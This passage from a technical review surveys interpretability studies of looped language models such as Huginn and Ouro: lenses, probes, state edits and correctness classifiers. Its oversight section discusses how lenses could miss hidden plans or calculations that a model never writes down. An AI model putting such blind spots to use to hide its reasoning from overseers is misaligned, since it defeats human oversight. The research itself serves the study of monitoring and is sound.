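A word read from the hidden states may have no effect on the answer, so Wang and Reid also edited the states. In one test, they took a concept that Huginn had already computed and was about to express, and swapped it for another. The new concept appeared among the model's top five next tokens in 124 of 126 trials, the best result of the three models they tested. In another test, they added a concept unrelated to what Huginn was computing and asked the model to name what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens, although the strongest edits improved the median rank from about 41,000 to 16,000. In the same test, Ouro-2.6B named the added concept first in 31 per cent of trials.

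Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its training, which scored a prediction after every loop, whereas Huginn's training scored only the last iteration. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways and the study includes only one of each type. The 98 per cent is limited evidence about intermediate steps, because it shows only that an edit can redirect a word already on its way to the output. Huginn might still be unable to report a result computed for use in a later step.

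The researchers also tested whether the models use intermediate concepts to reach their answers, by swapping a concept the answer depended on and checking whether the answer changed to match. It did in 25 of 192 trials (13 per cent) in Huginn, compared with 38 per cent in Ouro and 42 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model. Huginn answered only 44 per cent of the unedited questions correctly, which limits how often a swap could succeed. Its successes involved countries, months and animals. None of the 48 trials with numbers worked in Huginn or Ouro, so this test provides no causal evidence that either model uses intermediate values in arithmetic. They may still do so, since the lens may not have found the right directions to edit.

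Merin looked for the intermediate result a + b in the hidden states of Ouro-1.4B as it solved word problems with answers of the form a + b − c. Just before the last digit of a two-digit answer, the state contained a faint trace of a + b. When the problem was reworded to require a − b − c, the trace was of a − b instead. The trace accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation that remained after Merin removed the effects of the inputs and the answer. Replacing the trace's component of the state with the one from another problem changed the written digit in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random component and 91 per cent for the component that represented the answer.

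Even this small effect has two possible explanations. Ouro might compute a + b and then subtract c, or it might reach the answer another way and leave a trace equal to the answer plus c. Because a + b equals the answer plus c, reading the state cannot distinguish the two explanations. Merin considers it unresolved whether Ouro uses the value.

### Models that show more of their steps

Clearer results from other designs suggest that these methods can sometimes detect intermediate values. CODI is a model that learned to replace written reasoning with a short series of hidden vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested it on polynomial calculations in which each step needs the previous result. With three steps, both intermediate values were visible. With four or more, only the last one before the answer was visible, and the final input reached the answer by a separate route.

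*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that when looped transformers are trained on two-step factual questions, the connecting fact can often be decoded almost perfectly from the hidden state after the first loop. The models still generalise imperfectly, and the hidden state is quite unlike the vector that normally represents that fact as an input word. So a researcher can easily decode a value that is not in a convenient form for the model to use in its next pass. The DiscoLoop model feeds word vectors back into the loop along with the hidden state, and it reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training.

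The most direct evidence that intermediate steps happen in order comes from an experiment that tested the states without translating them into words. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied models that follow a path through a graph in a series of latent steps. The experimenters made pairs of problems that differed only in the links at a chosen depth. They then moved the latent state at one step from one problem to the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In one of the designs, the results formed a triangular pattern over steps and depths, as we would expect if the model used deeper links at later steps. The paper interprets this as a "soft" forward search, in which the model spreads outwards from the starting point without committing to a single path.

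A similar experiment is possible in Huginn with 2 * 3 + 1 and 2 * 4 − 1, which have different intermediate results, 6 and 8, but the same answer, 7. We could transfer states from the second problem to the first, one position and iteration at a time. If a transferred state carried only the intermediate 8, the first problem should now produce 8 + 1 = 9. Neither problem has this answer on its own, so a copied final answer wouldn't explain it, as it might if the second problem were 2 * 4 + 1. We would also have to show that the state didn't just carry the input 4, because replacing the 3 with a 4 in the first problem also gives 9.

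### What this means for oversight

People who oversee AI systems can search a written chain of thought for signs of deception or dangerous plans, although the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that reasoning a model never writes down can't be monitored this way. Von Busch hopes that lenses could eventually be used to monitor such reasoning if they work on larger models and pass causal tests, but considers the present findings far too preliminary to tell.

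In Huginn, the coda lens mainly shows earlier predictions of the next word. That could be useful, for instance if the prediction was "Sure" at an earlier iteration and then changed to the start of a refusal. The lens wouldn't show why the prediction changed, or what the model was preparing to write several sentences later.

The Jacobian lens could miss a plan that a model is holding for later use. It measures how a state influences a nearby later state, so information that is present but not currently affecting the next word produces almost no reading. Wang and Reid asked the models to keep lists of words in mind and found an average of 1.8 words in Huginn's states. Scoring the readings differently doubled this to 3.6, so the number reflects the method more than the model's memory.

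Merin's comparison of ten nearly identical prompts is much more sensitive, but the investigator has to know what to vary and write the variations. It can test a suspicion before a model's release, such as whether an applicant's nationality affects a decision, but it can't monitor a single live conversation for something unexpected. Trained classifiers can work on live conversations, though they may add little when the model also writes down its reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, for a version of Ouro that writes down its reasoning, a language model reading the visible text predicted correctness about as well as a classifier reading the hidden states.

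For now, Huginn can do little complex reasoning without writing out its steps, solving fewer than 5 per cent of GSM8K problems that way. The difficulty of reading intermediate steps from the hidden states will become more serious if later looped models can do most of their reasoning there. Before relying on a lens to monitor such a model, developers could train copies of it to carry out known hidden calculations and measure how many the lens detects. Otherwise, when the lens found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the model had done no hidden calculation or the lens had missed it.

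## Does the trajectory reveal whether the answer will be right?

People who oversee a model may not need to decode its intermediate steps if its hidden states show when an answer is wrong. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) tested whether Huginn's hidden states do this in *Latent Thinking Optimization*. They define a trajectory as the hidden states at every token position in the answer over 32 iterations. They call a trajectory correct if it leads to a correct answer, even by a lucky guess, and incorrect if a sound calculation ends with a slip in the last digit.

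### Why one question produces different trajectories

The researchers ran Huginn from different random starting states to get several trajectories for each question. Huginn tends to behave similarly from different starting states (path independence), so this should produce little variation. The researchers ran each of 1,000 test questions from SVAMP, a set of school math word problems, 20 times. With 32 iterations, all 20 answers were right for 486 questions and all were wrong for 454. Only 60 questions had both right and wrong answers, compared with 136 with 16 iterations.

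The remaining variation probably comes from near ties between tokens. If "5" and "6" have almost equal scores, a small remaining effect of the starting state can decide which one is chosen. The two runs then continue with different text, which changes the states at every later position. The paper doesn't specify whether Huginn always took the highest-scoring token, and random sampling would add further variation. Either way, a right and a wrong trajectory for the same question always belong to different written answers.

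### How right and wrong trajectories differ

Du and colleagues ran 100 trajectories per problem on SVAMP and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. For the problems that produced both right and wrong answers, they plotted the states in three dimensions with PCA. Correct trajectories lay close together and incorrect ones were more scattered, which they interpret as a lack of stable reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a word problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the incorrect group contains more varied text. They also suggest that abrupt early movement may reflect searching or backtracking, but any state that starts as noise and settles elsewhere has to move a long way at first.

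They then compared four measures at each iteration, using all the samples. Three of them depend on the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix of token states, which describe how strongly the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσ² and qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ, the measures are

- entropy: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
- effective rank: exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)
- anisotropy: the largest pᵢ.

The fourth measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the states locally, based on the distances between neighbouring states. Trajectories that led to correct answers had higher entropy, anisotropy and intrinsic dimension, and lower effective rank. The differences were small in the first iterations and grew later. Du and colleagues conclude that correct thinking carries richer information with less noise.

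Answer length could produce some of these differences. Suppose a three-token answer has p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and a 22-token answer has two values of 0.49 and twenty of 0.001. The short answer has higher entropy (1.04 against 0.84), slightly higher anisotropy (0.50 against 0.49) and much lower effective rank (3.0 against 7.6), the same pattern as in the correct trajectories. The paper doesn't compare answers of equal length.

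### A classifier for correctness

The researchers next trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right. At each iteration, they averaged the states over all the answer's tokens, which gave a sequence of 32 vectors. A two-layer transformer processed the sequence, and a small network turned its output into a probability that the answer was right. The training data contained five runs per question, or 50 for MBPP, which has few training problems.

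The table shows the results on test questions. The second column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, calculated from Huginn's success rate. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Dataset | Always predicting the common outcome (%) | Classifier accuracy (%) | AUC |
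|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 52 | 96 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 67 | 82 | 0.88 |
| MBPP | 72 | 79 | 0.81 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50 | 62 | 0.67 |

The classifier's accuracy was already good when it saw only the first few iterations, but it saw them at every position of a finished answer, so this isn't an early warning. Huginn's block receives the embedded text at each iteration, including the first few. For GSM8K, that text probably includes a written solution, since Huginn solves a third of the problems here but fewer than 5 per cent without writing out steps. A better test of early warning uses only the first ten tokens of the answer. On GSM8K, this reduced the AUC to 0.74 and the accuracy to 71 per cent, which is only slightly better than always predicting failure.

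### Using the classifier to choose answers

Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) uses the classifier's probability as a reward r. It generates 20 complete answers and selects one at random, with the odds weighted towards high rewards. The method maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from Huginn's normal behaviour, which gives each trajectory z the probability

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β),

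where π₀ is its probability under unmodified Huginn. To sample from this distribution, LTO draws one of the 20 candidates and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), repeating until it accepts one. With β = 0.1 and two candidates whose rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, it chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, it always takes the highest reward. A positive β limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. Huginn's weights and hidden states don't change, so LTO can't help if all 20 answers are wrong.

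The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM-Symbolic contains variants of GSM8K problems and has no training set, so the researchers used the GSM8K classifier for it.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, one answer | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Highest confidence score | 34.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 28.8 |
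| Huginn judges its answers in words | 26.2 | 19.3 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 22.6 |
| Vote weighted by the classifier | 37.5 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| LTO | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

Two existing formulas for scoring a path of hidden states barely changed the results. LTO's gain on SVAMP was small, and even perfect selection would have reached only 54.6 per cent, because few questions had both right and wrong answers to choose from. LTO worked better with 16 iterations, reaching 43.4 per cent on GSM8K and 56.0 per cent on SVAMP. Du and colleagues suggest that longer runs lose diversity through "overthinking". Ordinary convergence would also explain the loss, since a loop produces fewer different answers when its final state no longer depends on its starting state.

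Scoring a GSM8K answer took less than a tenth of a second and generating one took about 40 seconds, so almost all of the extra time is spent generating 20 answers.

The paper also proves that LTO's expected accuracy differs from what a perfect reward would achieve by at most √(4ε/β), where ε is the classifier's largest error on any candidate. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the classifier's high AUC doesn't show that ε is small, although the paper argues that it does. A classifier that gave every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 would have a perfect AUC and an ε of 0.51. With β = 0.1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.025, so the measured gains are better evidence than the proof.

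### What does the classifier detect?

The 96 per cent accuracy on SVAMP could come almost entirely from recognising which questions Huginn can solve. Huginn was always right or always wrong on 940 of the 1,000 questions, so knowing the usual outcome for each question would be enough to predict the correctness of at least 97 per cent of answers. SVAMP consists of systematic variations on seed problems, which probably makes solvable questions easier to recognise.

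Selection controls for difficulty because all 20 candidates are answers to the same question. On the 60 mixed questions, LTO's overall score implies about 53 correct choices, compared with 31 for a single unselected answer. With 16 iterations, LTO chose correctly on about 123 of the 136 mixed questions, compared with 66 for an unselected answer. The classifier therefore detects something beyond the question's difficulty.

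A classifier trained on the hidden states might be detecting errors in the written answer. The states at the answer's tokens contain information about its text, so the classifier could learn, for example, that an answer with a sum is usually wrong when the question asks how many are left. Training an equally large classifier on only the question and answer text would test this. Merin uses a similar baseline when looking for intermediate values, crediting a probe of the hidden states only for what it predicts beyond the same probe given the inputs. Du and colleagues report no text-only classifier, but in *Operational Proto-Introspection*, reading the text worked about as well as reading the states for Ouro.

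Another possibility is that the classifier may be detecting the model's confidence. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score gained 1.6 points on GSM8K, while LTO gained 5.9. This suggests that the classifier uses more than that score, but the comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers and the confidence score involved no such training. A fair control would be a classifier trained on the output probabilities for every token, which the paper doesn't include.

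Du and colleagues argue that the trajectory matters because their classifier's accuracy rose as they gave it more iterations, before levelling off. But giving it iterations 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 10 adds later states as well as more of the path, and a single late state might work just as well. They have no classifier that uses only the final state. Testing the final state alone, and the full set of states in shuffled order, would show whether the path adds anything.

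Results from ordinary language models make it less likely that the loop plays a special role. When the researchers treated the layers of OLMo-7B, two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B as successive steps, the classifier's AUC was 0.85 to 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.71 to 0.77 on CommonsenseQA. These figures are close to Huginn's on GSM8K and higher on CommonsenseQA, although none of these models repeats a layer.

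In the paper's tests of transfer between tasks, a classifier trained on CommonsenseQA improved the selection of answers to maths problems, and one trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones. A classifier wouldn't learn typical arithmetic mistakes from questions about everyday knowledge, so at least part of the signal must be more general. That part could reflect the model's confidence or some features of its writing style.

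None of these controls would show that the classifier recognises good reasoning, because correctness depends only on the question and the written answer. Testing for good reasoning would require labels that separate lucky right answers from reliable ones. For instance, researchers could change the numbers in each question that Huginn solved and record whether it still succeeded. If the classifier's score on the original answer predicted success on the changed question better than confidence did, the classifier would be detecting something closer to sound reasoning.

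### A stable answer can be wrong

An answer that has stopped changing is not necessarily right. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) tested Huginn and Ouro-1.4B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a science exam. They recorded each option's score after every iteration and distinguished agreement (the current choice matches the model's final choice) from accuracy (the current choice matches the answer key).

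When an earlier choice differs from the final one, the change can correct an error, spoil a right answer or replace one wrong answer with another. All three count as disagreement, but the change in accuracy depends only on how many answers were corrected minus how many were spoiled. The table shows these counts for Huginn as percentages, with 128 questions per exam. Huginn's choices were based on the scores of the option labels.

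| Iteration | MMLU, agrees with final | MMLU, correct | ARC, agrees with final | ARC, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| 4 | 52 | 21 | 21 | 24 |
| 8 | 56 | 30 | 40 | 14 |
| 16 | 84 | 36 | 77 | 22 |
| 24 | 94 | 35 | 91 | 21 |
| 32 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 21 |

On ARC, Huginn's agreement rose from 21 to 77 per cent between iterations 4 and 16, but its accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. On MMLU, the changes after iteration 4 corrected 24 answers, made 7 correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 30 cases.

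Luo and Yu found that Ouro's choices at the first three iterations matched its final choice 69 per cent of the time on MMLU and 73 per cent on ARC. They don't give a comparable breakdown into corrections and errors, so the main numerical evidence for that distinction comes from Huginn.

The answer Huginn settles on also depends on how researchers read it. Luo and Yu compared the label scores with the probability of each answer's full text, in a prompt that didn't list the options. On 32 ARC questions, switching to the second method reduced disagreement with the final choice from 34 to 6 per cent and raised the number of right answers from 8 to 14. The fall in disagreement was clear, but the sample was too small to establish a gain in accuracy. The two methods ended on the same answer for only 10 of the 32 questions.

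Most of the paper explains why scores can keep moving without changing the choice. Suppose options A, B and C have scores 5, 3 and 1. A stays ahead if all three scores rise by 2, if only A's rises, or if only C's rises by 3. To overtake A, B must gain more than 2 points on it, and C more than 4. A rule based on the size of the movement ignores these differences and recognises stable answers too late. But Luo and Yu's exact test uses the final scores, so it can't determine when a running model should stop. It also doesn't show whether the stable answer is right.

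### Predicting success without finding the steps

Hidden states can show whether an answer will be right even if they show no intermediate results. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to half the questions like (9 + 8) * 2 and guesses the rest, and that its state never contains the intermediate result 17. Suppose also that one number in its state, f, is 1 for familiar questions and 0 for the others. If the model gets 95 per cent of the familiar questions right and 5 per cent of the others, then for 95 per cent of all questions the linear rule "correct if f is above 0.5" correctly predicts whether the model's answer will be right.

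Conversely, a model could always compute 17 and then 34 but miscopy the result at random in one answer out of ten. A lens could find every intermediate result, but no classifier could predict the error from the states before the copying step. So a successful correctness classifier doesn't conflict with Lu and colleagues' failure to find a sequence of steps, and it isn't evidence that the steps exist.

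An appendix to *Latent Thinking Optimization* has a few examples that are more relevant to the steps themselves. Du and colleagues used the coda to decode Huginn's states on one-digit arithmetic for up to 64 iterations. For (3 * 2) + 1, the top token was a hyphen at iteration 16, 6 at iterations 32 and 48, and 7 at iteration 64. For (8 - 2) + 2, the top token was 6 from iteration 32 onwards, and Huginn got the question wrong. For (6 - 4) + 5, the top token was 2 at iteration 48. In all three examples, the result of the operation in brackets became the top token at some point, although that digit didn't appear in the question.

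The paper presents these examples as cases where the right answer rises or fails to rise, and doesn't comment on the intermediate results. In the first example, 6 comes before 7, as expected if the model has a latent chain of thought, and this happens well after iteration 16, where Lu and colleagues stopped. But the appendix shows only six chosen questions. In two of the others, the bracketed result was 1, but 1 also led at iteration 32 in questions where it wasn't the intermediate result. The 6 could also be a poor first answer that ignores the "+ 1", and later iterations could correct it without using the 6 to compute 7. Repeating Lu and colleagues' rank comparison over 64 iterations, with an irrelevant digit as a control, would show whether this order is common.

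## Does each iteration do something new or repeat the same work?

If Huginn found 6 at one iteration and used it to get 7 at a later one, the two iterations would do different jobs with the same weights. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so each can specialise in a different part of the work.

### Stages in an ordinary transformer

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) studied this specialisation by deleting or swapping whole layers in ordinary language models. The results suggested that the layers work in stages. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later proposed a version with three stages, which Blayney and colleagues adapt to looped models:

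- **Mixing.** Attention spreads information between positions, so the state at "bank" can reflect an earlier "river".
- **Embedding.** The middle layers build a representation of the text from which a simple classifier can answer questions well.
- **Refinement.** The last layers turn that representation into scores for particular next tokens.

To measure mixing, Blayney and colleagues use the entropy of the attention weights. If position i gives weight αᵢⱼ to position j, its entropy is Hᵢ = −Σ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ. This is 0 when all the weight falls on one token, and log i when it is spread evenly over all i tokens available. The mixing score for a text of T tokens is

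M = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ Hᵢ / log i, summed over i = 2, …, T.

The sum leaves out the first position, which can attend only to itself. In "the cat sat", if the second token divides its attention equally between "the" and "cat", its term is log 2 / log 2 = 1. If the third token divides its attention equally between "cat" and "sat" and gives none to "the", its term is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The mixing score is the average of these two terms, 0.82.

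The score measures how widely a layer spreads its attention, not which tokens it attends to. It would be 0 whether both tokens attended only to "the" or each attended only to itself.

### Ordinary stages inside a loop

In retrofitted Llama, each layer's mixing score quickly became constant over eight iterations, so the same rise and fall repeated with every pass through the block. We would expect this once the states settle, because attention then settles too. More surprisingly, the repeated pattern often resembles that of an ordinary model.

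For each iteration, Blayney and colleagues joined the scores of the prelude, that iteration's pass through the block, and the coda, in that order, into one profile. They correlated this profile with that of an ordinary model. The table gives the average correlation over iterations.

| Model | Layers looped | Layers outside the loop | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 8 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 |
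| Parcae-770M | 6 | 12 | Parcae trained with one iteration | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 0 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 4 | 4 | Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 |

The two highest figures partly describe layers that never repeat, since the prelude and coda make up more than half of each profile. Retrofitted Llama also inherited its layers from Llama, with the first and last stages in the prelude and coda and only the middle ones in the repeated block. Ouro is the clearest case of a model going through the whole sequence in every iteration, although its correlation of 0.47 is only moderate, while the paper's main text describes the resemblance as close. The designers of Ouro-2.6B duplicated the smaller model's layers, and each iteration goes through the sequence twice, once in each half of the block.

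Training at random depths might explain Parcae's result, because some training runs use a single iteration, which trains it as an ordinary model. To rule this out, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with exactly four iterations and scored only the last. These models also developed the stages of an ordinary model within each iteration. Adding input injection made the last iteration more like an ordinary model and the earlier ones less so, which shows that iterations with the same weights can mix information differently.

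Ouro's later iterations also undo some of the previous iteration's work. Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and found that the lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell early in each later iteration and then recovered. They suggest that the early layers convert the state back from a form suited to predicting the next token. Wang and Reid found related evidence using the question about the boot-shaped country. The middle layers of Ouro's second and third iterations both represented Italy, but an average linear map from one to the other preserved only about a tenth of the signal, while maps within an iteration preserved it. They conclude that Ouro converts its content into a form close to output words at the end of each iteration, then rebuilds it in the next.

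### Why Huginn's profile is different

Huginn's mixing profile also repeats from one iteration to the next, but it matches no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. The profile has only eight layers, so the correlation of −0.24 could easily arise by chance and doesn't show that Huginn runs the usual stages backwards.

They attribute the difference to normalisation. In many ordinary models, a few numbers in the hidden state grow enormous, which makes attention in some layers concentrate on a single token, usually the first. This produces much of the rise and fall in mixing. Huginn rescales its running state twice in every layer, so these values can't build up.

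Blayney and colleagues tested this by disabling the feedforward network that produces the large values in retrofitted Llama, and the model's mixing profile no longer resembled an ordinary model's. The result fits their explanation, but the network may have other functions, and they didn't alter Huginn itself. Ouro also fits the explanation, since it rescales its running state only once per pass through all 24 layers and its profile is somewhat like an ordinary model's. Training small copies of Huginn with and without the repeated normalisation would test the cause directly.

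Even without the ordinary stages, Huginn's four layers may divide the work in some other way. For instance, Lu and colleagues' lenses gave very different readings after R1 than after R4.

### Answers that become easier to read

Blayney and colleagues also tested how much useful information the states contain, using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each. The procedure was as follows:

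1. They joined each question to each of its options, making four texts, and ran them through the frozen model.
2. After every layer at every iteration, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a text, giving one vector per option.
3. They trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to turn each vector into a score, with the correct option scoring highest.
4. They measured how often the probe chose correctly on questions it hadn't seen.

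In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues call this iterative conceptual refinement. The timing agrees with the finding that 90 per cent of Huginn's predictions settle within 8 to 11 iterations. Some of the rise probably occurs because the hidden state starts out random.

Averaging hidden states over tokens hides where the improvement happens. Apart from a normalisation step, a linear probe's score for the average is the average of the scores it would give each token. Suppose the correct option leads by 10 points at one token and by 0 at nine others at iteration 5, and by 1 point at all ten at iteration 10. The average lead is 1 both times, so the probe would not detect that information had spread from one position to the rest.

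The researchers also trained a separate probe for every layer and iteration, so rising accuracy could mean either that one representation is getting clearer or that a new one is replacing it. Applying the probe from iteration 10 to the states at iteration 4 would help distinguish these. If the loop is refining one representation, the later probe should still work, though less accurately. If it fails where the probe trained on iteration 4 succeeds, the representation has changed.

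### Do attention heads change roles?

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of attention weights. For example, one head may attend mostly to the previous token while another attends to distant ones. Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether heads in looped models switch roles between iterations, which would let one set of parameters perform the functions of several layers.

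They described each head in the last layer of the recurrent block with eight numbers, including the share of its attention on the first token, the share on the previous token and how far back it attends on average. They then measured how much this description changed across iterations and divided that by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio of 0 means the head's role stays fixed, and a ratio near 1 means it changes about as much as two heads typically differ.

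Huginn's ratio was between 0.15 and 0.23 on the five sets of prompts. Retrofitted OLMo's was at most 0.02, and Ouro-1.4B's was between 0.40 and 0.52. In Ouro, about half of the movement was a shift common to all heads. In every model, the heads kept their identities far better than chance. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that studying the heads at one iteration is enough to understand their roles at every iteration.

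But a head can keep a fixed role while the tokens it attends to change. The eight numbers don't show which tokens receive the attention, and they are averages over many positions and prompts. The researchers' other attention test shows that the target can change. They took 150 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions normally require combining facts from several passages, and inserted the sentence "The answer to the question is X" before each one. At each iteration, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to X, compared with what X would receive if attention were spread evenly over the whole prompt.

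In Huginn, this attention grew gradually from 0.43 to 2.04 times the even level. If X made up 2 of 100 tokens, its share of the attention would rise from about 0.9 to 4.1 per cent. In Ouro-1.4B, the attention rose from 0.12 to 1.95 times the even level, mostly in the first two iterations. It stayed close to the even level in Parcae and retrofitted OLMo, and fell to 0.01 times that level in LoopUS. These figures average all the heads in one layer, so a model with a low figure could still retrieve the answer through individual heads or other layers.

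An attention head's target depends on how its query matches keys from earlier positions. The query is computed from the current state, so the target can change as the state changes, even though the head's weights are fixed. Huginn's gradual rise could mean that the query is becoming more precise, which would be refinement, or that Huginn identifies what is being asked before it retrieves the answer. The prompt states the answer, so the test measures whether the model can find a phrase, not whether it can combine facts.

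### The same instruction with a different result

Iterations with repeated roles can still do new work, just as a loop in a computer program can repeat one instruction and produce something new each time. Suppose a prompt lists the arrows 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9 in shuffled order and asks where four steps from 3 lead. Repeating the instruction "replace the current number with the one its arrow points to" gives 11, 6, 2 and then 9. If each step puts all its attention on one arrow, the attention entropy is 0 every time, as it would be if the model had read the same arrow four times. A constant mixing score is therefore compatible with both refinement and new work at each step.

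In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on this task, with 16 numbers arranged in a cycle. Training never supplied the intermediate numbers. In a model with four layers and eight iterations, probes found successive numbers along the path at successive stages of the loop. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned the task, the intermediate numbers became readable only between layers 26 and 30.

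The number of steps the models took per iteration depended on how many iterations they were trained with. With 16 iterations for eight steps, two of three models took about one step per iteration. With four iterations, the models took several steps in each.

To check that the model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues copied in the state at the answer position from a run with the same arrows but a different starting number. The model usually gave the other run's answer. This shows that the state affects the answer, but the result would be the same if the state already held a rough version of the final answer. Copying the state between prompts with different arrows is a better test. If the state contains only the current number, the remaining steps should follow the new prompt's arrows and reach a number that neither prompt would normally give. This happened in only one of five models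 with eight iterations, so the causal evidence for separate steps is weaker than the probe evidence.

The state can also determine which operation the weights perform. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped models on similar paths and found that an iteration could advance one step, advance two steps or stay at the answer. They froze a model's weights and trained a linear layer to adjust the state before one extra iteration. One adjustment raised the accuracy of moving one step from 48.2 to 99.6 per cent, and another made the same weights move two steps with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Copying only the attention patterns from adjusted runs into unadjusted ones reproduced part of the effect.

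Wu and colleagues trained these adjustments for this purpose, so their experiment shows what a shared block can do when its state changes in the right way, but not whether Huginn's states change that way.

### New work in Huginn's early iterations

Any new work in Huginn has to happen before the states settle, mostly in the first ten or so iterations. Wang and Reid found that a small change in Huginn's state had almost the same average effect on nearby later states at every iteration, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. That suggests Huginn repeats one operation throughout, but repeating an operation can still produce something new each time, as when following a chain of arrows one step at a time.

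Sesodia and colleagues suggest several reasons why Lu and colleagues found little sign of separate steps in Huginn. Lu and colleagues used lenses and did not train probes. Huginn was also trained with random depths and truncated gradients, which may not favour separate steps. The small models were each trained at one depth, on a task with a definite value at every step, and unlike Huginn they received the iteration number.

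*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of random depth. It compares models trained at fixed and variable depths on chains of stored facts, with a separate probe for each intermediate fact at every layer and iteration. For Huginn itself, the arrow task would separate the hypotheses if the model could do it without writing out the steps. If the iterations carry out successive steps, longer paths should need more iterations, and a probe for the current number should find 11, 6 and 2 before 9. If they refine an answer, the probe should find 9 from the start, with increasing confidence. If Huginn had to be fine-tuned to do the task, the fine-tuning itself might create the steps.

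## Does the path matter, or only where it ends?

A loop that follows a chain of arrows by replacing one number with the next has to keep track of its position. If someone changes the number halfway through, the loop follows the remaining arrows from the wrong point and ends in the wrong place. Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn to be path-independent, so that its state reaches the same limiting behaviour from any starting state. Whether a path-independent loop can still keep track of its position depends on how it stores its intermediate results.

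### The same end from different starts

Geiping and colleagues support path independence with plots in which up to five runs of the same token, each from a different random start, soon converge to the same fixed point or orbit. They report the same for drifts. The plots cover selected tokens from three conversations: the omelette question, the question about *Faust* and the message about a bomb. Some plots show 40 directions, but none gives the remaining distance between the runs. Two runs could also follow the same orbit but stay at different points on it, and that gap would be a lasting effect of where they started.

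The answers provide broader evidence. In Du and colleagues' repeated runs, 94 per cent of the word problems came out either right every time or wrong every time.

Geiping and colleagues begin each token's loop from the previous token's final state, which saves one or two iterations. They call this warm start a continuous chain of thought, because the hidden state passes from one token to the next without first being turned into a word. It needed no extra training, and on some subjects, such as philosophy, the loop stopped early for more tokens.

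Starting a token's loop from the previous token's final state, called a warm start, saves iterations, and this saving has been described as reuse of earlier computation. But the previous token's state may simply be a better starting point than noise because it already looks like a typical Huginn state. Starting from the final state of a token in an unrelated conversation would distinguish the two explanations. If that saved just as many iterations, the saving would not come from reusing computation about the current text. If the loop is path independent, a warm start can make it converge sooner but can't change the final state, unless the loop stops while the starting state still affects the result.

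### What path independence rules out

If Huginn is path-independent, its state after enough iterations depends on the embedded prompt but not on the random starting state. So if the final state depends on information in an early state, the block must be able to recompute that information from the prompt. The block may still use the early states to reach the final one.

Suppose the arrows are again 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, and the state has four slots. At every iteration, the first slot reads the 3 from the prompt and looks up where its arrow leads. Each of the other slots looks up where the arrow from the previous slot's number leads. Whatever the slots contain at the start, the first is correct after one iteration, the second after two, and so on, so after four iterations the state is (11, 6, 2, 9). This loop is path-independent, but it still works in series, because no slot can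 be correct until the previous one is.

Now suppose someone changes the first slot of the finished state from 11 to 3. The next four states are

- (11, 11, 2, 9)
- (11, 6, 6, 9)
- (11, 6, 2, 2)
- (11, 6, 2, 9).

The error moves along the slots, makes the answer wrong for one iteration, and disappears. Someone who checked only the end of a long run would conclude that the first slot had no effect on the answer. To detect serial steps in a path-independent loop, an experimenter has to alter the state and then read the output after each of the next few iterations.

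Path independence rules out storing anything that the prompt doesn't determine. For example, the hidden state can't have a single slot that holds only the current number in a chain, because that number depends on where the slot started and how many iterations have passed. The hidden state also can't preserve a random choice between two equally good approaches from one iteration to the next.

### Noise at the start of the loop

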